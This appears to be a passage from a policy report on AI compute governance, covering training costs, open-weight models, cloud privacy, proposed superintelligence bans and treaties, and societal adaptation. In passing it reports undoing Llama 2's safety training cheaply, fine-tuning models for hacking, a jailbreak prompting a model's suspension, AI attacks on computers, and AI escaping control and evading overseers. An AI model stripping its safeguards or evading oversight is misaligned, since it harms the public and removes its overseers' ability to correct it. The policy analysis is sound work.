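|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Llama 3.1 405B | $91 million |
| Nothing | DeepSeek-V3 | $8 million |
| Open weights, large amount of further training | DeepSeek-R1 | $430,000 |
| Open weights, a billion tokens of further training | Kimi K3 | $1,300 to $13,000 |

Some uses need no further training. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mozilla publishes the code for its Firefox repairs before the repaired browser reaches users. For six releases, GLM 5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than finding unknown flaws, as Mythos did, because the repair shows where the flaw is. It is still a real offensive capability, and no company can withdraw it.

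Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company tested how dangerous further training could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was already several months old and that the company did not consider highly dangerous in either field. OpenAI has more expertise than almost any malicious group, so this is fairly good evidence that the starting model limits what someone renting computing power can achieve. However, the test covered only one model from 2025, and the limit rises with every stronger release.

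Developers can also try to lower the limit by leaving dangerous material out of the original training, as Moonshot says it did with hacking data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data of a model with 6.9 billion weights. The model then resisted attempts to teach it the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of such text, a better result than earlier safeguards for open models achieved. But by the usual formula, training on that much text takes only about nine H100 hours, or less than $30 of rent, so the result doesn't show that a filtered model would resist a group with $100,000.

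The cheaper version of the argument gives a reason to doubt that closed models such as Mythos can stay unique for long, but it depends on somebody publishing a strong model first. Hendrycks and his co-authors could therefore accept every figure in the table above and cite them as support for their proposed ban on releasing the most dangerous weights. Private training from scratch would still be possible under such a ban, at the much higher price.

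### Privacy, price and skill

The premise that a provider need not know what its customer computes is most plausible for small jobs. Massed Compute advertises servers that a customer shares with nobody "for extra privacy and security", and thousands of ordinary businesses want that. A customer who rents a few of them for a week to adapt an open model doesn't stand out as one who wants 3,250 chips for three months would. Heim points out that the provider always knows how many chips a customer uses and for how many hours, which he thinks "already gets you a long way". The provider can also cut the customer off at any moment, which a chip seller cannot do. Renters who use the least compute therefore have the best chance of privacy. A renter who hopes to match a leading model would need a cover story that satisfies a supplier for months, though an AI start-up already has one.

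Renters also need chips to be available when they want them, which the hourly price doesn't guarantee. In early 2026 the market was so tight that SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster to buying drugs. The research firm's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April. The index's average rental price hardly moved between January and March, at $2.80 to $2.83, so it didn't reveal the shortage. Contract prices did rise, from $1.50–$2.05 in January to $2.10–$2.70 in April. SemiAnalysis also assumes that customers pay a quarter of the rent in advance on contracts of three months or more, which would be about $52 million for the 10²⁶ run.

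By late November conditions had turned in the renters' favour. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus, and days later its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said that AI start-ups were quietly looking for others to rent their servers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, links the surplus partly to the American curbs on Chinese customers, which left more chips for others. If this is right, keeping one group of renters out makes renting easier for everyone else. The surplus seems to be mainly in newer chips, though, since the H100's price rose by 2% in the last week of November while the B300's fell by 6%. A group that isn't in a hurry could wait for favourable conditions, though it couldn't rely on getting them.

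Skill is the hardest of the three to quantify. Published reports explain what worked, but they leave out much of what engineers learn from their failures. Few people have kept a training run going on thousands of chips, and they are well paid. AI systems may eventually replace these engineers. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, describe a threshold at which AI agents could improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with help from no more than "a handful of people with generic technical skills". A thief who stole such agents would not need a research team. Clymer and colleagues call the routes to this threshold speculative and say that AI may never cross it.

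Clymer and colleagues' definition also requires "little compute", by which they mean less than 100 times what the leading developers use for training. Renting 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4 would cost about $100 billion. AI agents could therefore remove the need for experts while training still cost far more than any private group could afford. Small renters would pose the greatest danger if the agents needed only a tiny fraction of that limit, but Clymer and colleagues do not estimate how much compute the agents would need.

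## The case for stopping dangerous models before they are trained

A private group can rent enough chips to train a moderately capable model, but matching a leading one still takes tens of thousands of chips for months. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett concludes that a government that wants to keep a catastrophic capability out of the world should stop the training run. He does not ask whether governments should halt AI development now. He asks whether they could still do so if they later decided to, and argues as follows:

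1. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large data centre, which a government can find and inspect.
2. Running the finished model takes only a few chips, which a government may never find.
3. Once a model exists, its developer cannot prove to anyone else that every copy is gone.
4. A government that wants to be sure nobody is using the model would therefore have to monitor even small clusters of chips, everywhere.
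5. This is so much harder than monitoring training that the controls have to come before the training run.

Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Suppose that an American company trains a model that can design new pathogens, and the US government orders the company to destroy it. Even if the company wipes every drive it has, Chinese officials would have to take its word for this, because a copy fits on a single undeclared drive. A tamper-proof record of the training run wouldn't prove deletion either, since people with access to the chips may be able to recover the weights from physical traces of the computation, and the developer has as much access as anyone. Barnett would have governments at least monitor what the developer runs and watch for leaks, but a copy could have leaked before the monitoring began.

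How much a stored copy of a dangerous model matters depends on whom a government distrusts. When Anthropic suspended two of its models in June 2026, it kept the weights, and doing so did not help any criminal. If the goal is to keep a capability from terrorists, a well-guarded copy is acceptable, which is why Hendrycks and his co-authors can tolerate several governments holding dangerous models. But a rival government that fears the model's owner would see the same copy as a threat, as would anyone who thinks the model might escape its owner's control.

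### What counts as "catastrophically dangerous"

The argument applies to models that Barnett calls "catastrophically dangerous". A model qualifies if it meets any one of four criteria:

- It can cause catastrophic harm directly.
- It can substantially help to develop a model that causes such harm.
- Someone could modify it so that it causes such harm.
- Someone could modify it so that it helps to develop a harmful model.

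The two criteria about modification could cover many models, because modifying a model is cheap, as DeepSeek-R1 showed. On a broad reading, any strong open-weight model might meet them because it could be modified into something more dangerous. Anyone can already download such models, so on that reading the window that Barnett wants to keep open would have closed.

He interprets his definition more narrowly. His plan would let people keep using existing models because, he says, they are not catastrophically dangerous, but he doesn't offer a test that would show this. He concedes that nobody knows how to measure whether a model is capable enough to set off dangerous AI development without human help.

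The definition will probably cause the most trouble with models that automate AI research. Companies are racing to build these models, and their danger is less obvious than a pathogen-designing model's. If the best models of late 2026 already help substantially in building a catastrophic successor, they meet the definition, and controls on training would come too late for them.

A vague definition doesn't invalidate the argument about copies and deletion, but it leaves open how urgent the controls are and how much they should forbid. Barnett thinks this uncertainty favours acting early, because governments may recognise the point of no return only after they have passed it. Someone less worried could reply that governments would give up real benefits to avoid a danger without knowing where it begins.

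His immediate recommendations are less burdensome than a ban, which weakens this reply. He wants governments to track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated, pay for better monitoring technology, make developers report what their models can do, and start talking to rival governments. These measures keep a later halt possible without stopping any training runs.

### Why chips are easier to control than models

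Compute has four properties that make it a good target for regulation, according to Sastry and colleagues:

- **Detectable:** a large training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power.
- **Excludable:** whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once.
- **Quantifiable:** inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they are.
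- **Made by a concentrated supply chain:** one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

The other inputs to AI score worse than computing power. Nobody can take back a published algorithm, and a researcher's talent is hard to measure. Sastry and colleagues rate a finished model low on detectability and medium on excludability. They expect governments to regulate the use of AI as well, but don't think this would be enough for the worst risks. Regulators could not find every copy in use, and a single small use could have very large effects. For example, someone who gets a pathogen design from a model can send it anywhere.

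A government that monitors computation could learn almost anything about people, because they do much of their private and working lives on computers. Regulators can limit this risk by ignoring nearly all computers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. They would exempt consumer hardware and small clusters, and they hope for technology that shows an inspector only whether a computation broke the rules. They also warn that companies could capture the regulator and that hackers could use a remote off switch to shut down other people's chips, so they want whoever holds these powers to be subject to court review and public reporting.

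This reply works only while dangerous training needs industrial quantities of chips. If better methods keep reducing the compute required, regulators will have to inspect smaller and smaller clusters, which will intrude more on privacy. Barnett thinks controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### The comparison with uranium

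Supporters of these controls often compare AI chips with uranium. Nuclear fuel and AI models both require a physical input that few can produce and a slow, expensive process (enrichment or training), and both have peaceful and harmful uses. Governments have tracked uranium for decades with export controls, serial numbers and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Sastry and colleagues think this system is part of the reason no terrorist has ever used a nuclear weapon.

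In one respect, AI chips look easier to control than the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers monitor. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

The comparison with uranium is imperfect in three ways. Uranium is radioactive, so border guards can detect it with instruments that don't detect chips. A chip is more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium than the uranium itself, because it can be used repeatedly. A capable model has far more uses than enriched uranium, so its owner's intentions are harder to infer.

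The most serious difference from nuclear weapons is that someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and can skip the training. A stolen weapon design still leaves the thief needing uranium or plutonium, and states have often failed at that stage. The system of nuclear controls has survived leaked designs and the arrival of several new nuclear powers, including North Korea, but a system for keeping a dangerous model out of circulation might not survive one leak. The comparison therefore supports controls on chips and training, but gives little reason to expect that a model can be contained once it exists.

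### A draft agreement between states

The strictest detailed proposal also comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Barnett co-wrote it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with a commentary. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues fear that such a system would escape human control and cause human extinction, and they would halt progress towards it for decades if necessary. They expect a halt would also reduce misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals.

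The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to hand over its code and data in advance and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began. Smaller runs would need no permission, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

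A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of existing models. DeepSeek-R1 would probably have exceeded it, since its training took 147,000 chip-hours, or about 2 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula. Small changes would remain legal. By the same arithmetic, someone could train Kimi K3 on about 16 billion more tokens before reaching the monitoring threshold, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less training than that. Sastry and colleagues report that in 2023, researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

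Scher and colleagues accept this limitation. Between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and it isn't feasible to stop people from using the ones with public weights. The agreement would therefore do little about the hacking skills of today's open models, but it is meant to prevent the training of much stronger ones.

#### Finding the chips

To enforce these limits, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into a registered and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Under favourable assumptions, a cluster of that size would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

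The definition also counts memory, which limits an unregistered cluster to 1,280 gigabytes. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,560 gigabytes, so even the one server needed to run it today would have to be registered. This makes the rule somewhat more useful against finished models than Barnett's argument suggests. But smaller models would still fit on an unregistered cluster, and nobody knows how large a model has to be to be catastrophically dangerous.

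Detection is the weakest point. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. By the formula used for rental costs, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month and 10²⁵ in about ten months, so a hidden cluster of that size could break the central rule before anyone noticed. Scher and colleagues would supplement satellites and power records with sales records, rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, and inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice. These methods might well catch a company, but they would be less effective against a government hiding its own chips.

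#### Restricting research

The agreement would also ban some research, because better methods would otherwise let developers build stronger models within the same limits. The ban would cover research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training over unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

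Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that probably hundreds of them are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could interview these people regularly and track where they work. However, a few researchers with ordinary computers and a new idea could easily escape attention.

Restricting research is probably the hardest part for a free society to accept, and Scher and colleagues concede that it is normally a bad idea. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some knowledge about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone discovered it, even in private. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional, so it is unclear whether the US government could do the same for AI.

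#### Who would be in charge

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto. Critics can fairly object that two governments would gain control over the most important technology of the age and the means to watch the people who work on it. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because it may leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Whether this persuades a reader depends on how likely they think superintelligence is. Someone who expects it within a few years may accept a good deal of surveillance to prevent it, but a sceptic will see no benefit that justifies the surveillance.

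The United States and China would also have to agree to this, and neither government was worried enough to do so in mid-2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Members would refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out. If that and sanctions both failed, the draft agreement would allow sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Members would promise not to retaliate for strikes that followed its rules. Such threats may be credible against a small country, but enforcing the agreement against China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power.

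Barnett has two replies to the objection that states will refuse. First, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties although they deeply distrusted each other. Second, of the 15 ways he lists in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, he classes refusal by states as reversible, since leaders can change their minds. He considers the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

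The START precedent shows that rivals can accept inspectors once they want an agreement, but not that they will want this one. Military data centres would be especially hard to inspect because they may contain secrets as well as AI chips. Less intrusive checks, such as satellite images and purchase records, might partly replace visits. If the two sides could not trust any form of monitoring, Barnett's fallback is to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they are off, but everyone would then lose the use of existing AI models too.

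### Thresholds in force

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 also set thresholds in FLOP, but they use them to decide which developers have safety and reporting duties, and neither law forbids a training run of any size. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ FLOP and requires developers to publish information about the safety of new models and report critical incidents. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework.

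| Training compute | Rental cost at $2.95 per H100-hour | Rule above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | $21,000 | Draft agreement: inspectors must approve the run |
| 10²³ FLOP | $207,000 | Draft agreement: no further training of existing models |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $2.1 million | Draft agreement: no training |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $21 million | EU AI Act: duties for the developer |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $207 million | SB 53: duties for the developer |

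The draft agreement's ban starts at a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's extra duties, and at a hundredth of California's threshold. A start-up that carried out the $2.1 million run would break the agreement, but would face no special duties under either law's threshold today.

Belfield explains that governments would rather regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but often nobody knows what a model can do until its developer has trained it, or even released it. A compute threshold picks out the few models that deserve a closer look and spares other developers the paperwork. He suggests that governments could first require a risk assessment before the largest training runs, and eventually require permission. An international agency would check each country's rules, and countries that failed the check could not import the most advanced chips. This milder approach would give governments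 an incentive to join without a general ban on training, and it could start with existing laws.

### The proposed American ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it the same month. It has not become law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, the sponsors cite recent cases in which AI systems broke into other companies' computers and complain that developers have not kept their promises to pause when their models outgrow the safeguards.

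*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes a bill that would permanently ban the development and use of superintelligence. The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. People who break or evade these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

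The summary defines superintelligence by what a system can do, with no limit in FLOP. A system counts if it matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, if someone could easily modify it to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition addresses the danger more directly than a compute threshold does, and it would cover a dangerous model that took little compute to train. However, a developer may not know whether a training run is legal until it has finished. The definition could also apply to products already on sale. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Axios reported that the company's president thought it might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

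The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. If Barnett is right about deletion, the agency could watch a company wipe its servers without knowing whether a copy remained. The pause on development therefore fits his argument better than the ban does, because it acts before anyone knows what a new model can do.

Sanders had already introduced a bill aimed at compute in March. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. That would limit how much compute American developers could add, but it would not stop them from training models in their existing data centres.

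### Delay instead of a ban

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants to slow AI progress without stopping it. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, the group's plan is for the United States and China to agree on a slowdown that each can verify, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040. Companies in several countries would keep developing stronger models, but slowly, and would disclose everything except the weights.

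A slowdown partly answers the objection that a halt would deprive the world of medical advances and economic growth. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group is "not exactly de-growthers", and argues that people can enjoy the growth only if they avoid the risks that come with it. Scher and colleagues argue that under their stricter plan, people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones, and would lose only the further benefits of more capable general models. Those benefits could be very large over several decades, and Scher and colleagues list their loss among the drawbacks of the plan.

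The slowdown still needs most of the same inspections, and the proposal acknowledges that Congress is gridlocked and relations with China are tense. It also assumes people will use the extra years well. Sastry and colleagues raise the same issue about compute controls in general. As the compute needed for a given capability falls, these controls may only affect when the capability spreads and who gets it first, and society would have to use the delay to prepare.

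## The case for preparing society for the spread of capabilities

If controls on chips and training only delay the spread of a dangerous capability, much depends on how people use the delay. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, would put most of the effort into defence. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she shares most of Hendrycks and his co-authors' worries: advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, some people will try, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. But she doesn't accept that governments must therefore indefinitely prevent such models from spreading. She thinks a serious attempt would fail and would take away a good deal of people's freedom.

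### Why a fixed capability is hard to hold

Toner starts by observing that training the world's best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. A government that wants to follow the leading developers has what she calls a frontier target, and can keep monitoring the largest computing clusters. If it instead wants to keep everyone from obtaining a particular capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, it has a fixed-capability target and must monitor more people every year.

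She illustrates this with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which engineers keep finding ways to build a bomb with less uranium and lower enrichment. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

The faster the costs fall, the sooner inspections would become intolerable. Toner thinks a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. If that took twenty years, a government could contain a given capability for a long time without inspecting many people.

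She objects to chip controls less than her title suggests. She writes that export controls are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement, but that they can realistically limit how many groups build the huge clusters that leading models need. She also finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two, which she also favours.

### Adaptation buffers

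Toner calls the gap between leading models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", during which people can prepare. It begins when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when bad actors can easily get it.

Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer at either end. Developers can delay its end by keeping new models private for a while. Researchers can bring its start forward by recognising the danger sooner, for instance with trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

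She suggests using the time to help power and water companies rework their security, to build defensive tools with the best available models, and to plan for recovery from a major attack. For biological threats, she lists screening of DNA orders, better disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines that work against many pathogens. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch.

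Many of these measures have little to do with AI. Helen Toner said in an interview on *The Cognitive Revolution* that biosecurity also depends on ordinary police work, such as how early the FBI detects a plot. Even where AI helps defenders, somebody has to turn a model into a product that the operator of a water treatment plant can install. Toner expects a dangerous transition, because a teenager can start using a new model long before thousands of infrastructure operators have reviewed their old code.

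### From a capability to a harm

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a more systematic way to look for defences. They divide the path from a new capability to its damage into five stages and ask what could interrupt it just before each one. In one of their examples, a criminal tries to steal an arms manufacturer's secrets by spear phishing, using AI to write fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient.

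| Stage | What happens | What could prevent it or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that writes convincing personal messages | Train the model to refuse such requests |
| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to the model | Release it in stages, or only through a monitored service |
| Use | The criminal sends messages to the manufacturer's staff | **Avoidance:** make staff contact details hard to find, and punish offenders |
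| Initial harm | An employee is fooled, and the criminal copies weapon designs | **Defence:** train staff, flag suspicious emails, and require a colleague's approval to open sensitive files |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the designs and builds the weapon | **Remedy:** keep misleading documents on the servers, and discourage experts from working for that state |

The measures in the first two rows change what the model can do or who has it. Those in the other three are adaptation, and they still work if the criminal has downloaded an open-weight model or trained one in private. Many would also help against an attacker who doesn't use AI. For example, Bernardi and colleagues suggest preparing for an attack on a power grid with backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

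Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer world. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance.

New capabilities keep arriving, so Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of identifying risks, finding and comparing possible responses, then carrying out the best ones and measuring whether they work. They call a society resilient if it can keep doing this. Knowing what to do is often not enough. For example, it took decades to introduce measures against smoking even after its harms were widely understood.

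Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about how well their example measures would work, and they want adaptation to complement controls on models. Their co-author Lennart Heim also helped write the case for governing compute.

### What counts as extraordinary

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are more sceptical of controls. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies can release. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

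- It is precautionary, so it restricts people because of harm that officials anticipate and nobody has yet demonstrated.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that somebody else might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be. The American order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 arguably had all three, since the government acted against the developer over one reported jailbreak and didn't go through Congress. Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence has the first two, but Congress would have to pass it. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on chips a modest intervention, because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods.

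They use nuclear nonproliferation to show how demanding stronger measures can be. It has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They argue that it was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. They see no equivalent for AI, since the core techniques are well known and rival states can match leading models within months. A government determined to contain AI would have to keep adding restrictions, such as licences for new models, limits on open weights and perhaps limits on where researchers may move.

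Supporters of compute governance can reply that advanced chips are a physical bottleneck for training a leading model, though much less of one for running a finished copy. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection is therefore stronger against attempts to contain a model that has already spread than against controls on training the next one.

They also warn that governments have overreacted to digital technology before. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. The precedent is a fair warning about overreach, but encryption software could not by itself have caused a pandemic.

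Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, which they say has worked for computer security. For years, automated tools have found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone can download these tools, and defenders have gained more from them than attackers have, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions were painful, as when 15-year-olds took down major websites in the early years of the internet.

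The biggest problem with their proposal is that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the US federal government is bad at all of these. An order to an AI company needs only the executive branch. They use this same difficulty to explain why governments neglect resilience. If the government can't improve, the realistic alternative to extraordinary controls may be no adequate protection. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives governments a selfish reason to try anyway, which is that a country's gains from AI depend on how much is left after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

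### Patching software before attackers catch up

Project Glasswing deliberately created an adaptation buffer by giving selected defenders early use of Claude Mythos Preview. This makes people safer only if someone finds a flaw, confirms that it is real, reports it, writes a patch and gets users to install it. AI has made finding flaws far faster, but the other steps still depend heavily on people.

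Progress on open-source software is the easiest to follow. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, recorded the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) published newer totals in November.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects notified | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to them | 1,596 | 5,087 |
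| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to work through the remaining reports, even if no new ones arrived.

Some of the reports in the backlog are wrong or trivial, so the backlog is less alarming than it looks. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an independent check. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor flaws, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck. Of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck had found only two that attackers had exploited. The flaws may not have been very useful to attackers, or defenders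 may have patched them in time.

However, VulnCheck's harshest comparison, of 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, is misleading because most of those findings are candidates that Anthropic has not yet reported to anyone. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the figure of 217 covers only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 also includes patches from maintainers who never answered the report. Neither figure includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft make to their own products.

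Organisations that repair their own code can be much faster. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. The Linux kernel project, which is open-source and has many paid contributors, patched more than a thousand in October, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Paying more maintainers may therefore improve security as much as giving more people access to Mythos.

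A patch protects only those who install it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* describes a survey of 13,000 organisations. They had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% the year before. Delay is especially risky because attackers can use a published patch to develop an attack, as the GLM 5.3 experiment with Firefox showed.

Attackers are already using AI capabilities that have spread. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software that they combine with cheap open models or illegally resold model access. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the agency thinks standard good practice could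 prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. This is encouraging for people who favour defence, since it requires no new inventions. But organisations neglected the same advice for years before these attacks, and a few more months of warning may not change that.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) also says that attackers will probably benefit more at first, because AI can shorten an attack more easily than it can shorten the work of coordinating a response across an organisation. It says limits on access may give defenders more time but are unlikely to last. In the longer run, defenders could gain the advantage if AI continuously checks and repairs their systems, which they can inspect more fully than attackers can.

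### Biological threats and harms that leave no time

A company can copy a patch at almost no cost and send it to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and then given to millions of people. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, consider Mythos an easy case in some ways, because a few weeks may have been all the owners of important software needed. Biological defences take so much longer that the government would have to start on them before a dangerous model exists.

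Avoidance may be quicker. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that someone with the design for a pathogen still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests, and governments can track dangerous materials. A careless supplier could weaken these controls, but an attacker would still have to complete the remaining steps.

Critics can reply that societies usually adapt after something has gone wrong, and that an engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone had learned from it. Defenders answer that preparation can start before the first attack. An adaptation buffer begins with a forecast, and disease monitoring or protective equipment would also be useful in a natural pandemic. They add that controls can fail too. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that a single breakthrough that makes training cheap could defeat nonproliferation,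 and that the damage would be greater if nobody had invested in resilience.

This answer works when people can build the defence before the buffer runs out. It is much less reassuring if preparing for a pathogen takes years and the model that can design it stays private for only a few months. Toner acknowledges that buffers may be too short, and says she doesn't like our chances if several new threats arrive together within a few years. In such cases, delaying or halting training could be worth major sacrifices even if the pause didn't last.

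Toner also leaves out the danger that people lose control of AI, arguing that humanity has long experience with the misuse of new tools but none with machines more capable than itself. Bernardi and colleagues do apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI, and they suggest audits and mandatory human oversight. Those measures would do little against a system that had already escaped and could evade its overseers, so there is still a case for preventing the training of such a system even if society prepares for misuse.

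The choice between holding a finished model, preventing its training and preparing for its spread depends on four questions of fact. The first is whether cloud providers can recognise a dangerous training run among their customers' work. If they can't, a group with enough money can get around any one developer's precautions by renting computing power. The second is whether controls on chips hold, even when a customer uses chips in another country over a network. Governments can prevent dangerous training only if these controls hold. The third is how fast training gets cheaper. The faster its cost falls, the more people a government must watch, and the sooner control becomes either oppressive or useless. The fourth is how long others take to match a restricted model. Several years might be enough to build up biological defences, while a few months would leave time for little more than patching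 the most important software.

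## What cloud providers can see of their customers' training

The case for private training assumes that a company can rent out chips without knowing what its customers compute. The company doesn't need to see their code or data, but it does need a good deal of other information to bill them and keep its machines running. For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read privacy policies to find out what information providers collect.

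| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes | Only by changing the computation, probably at a cost in speed |
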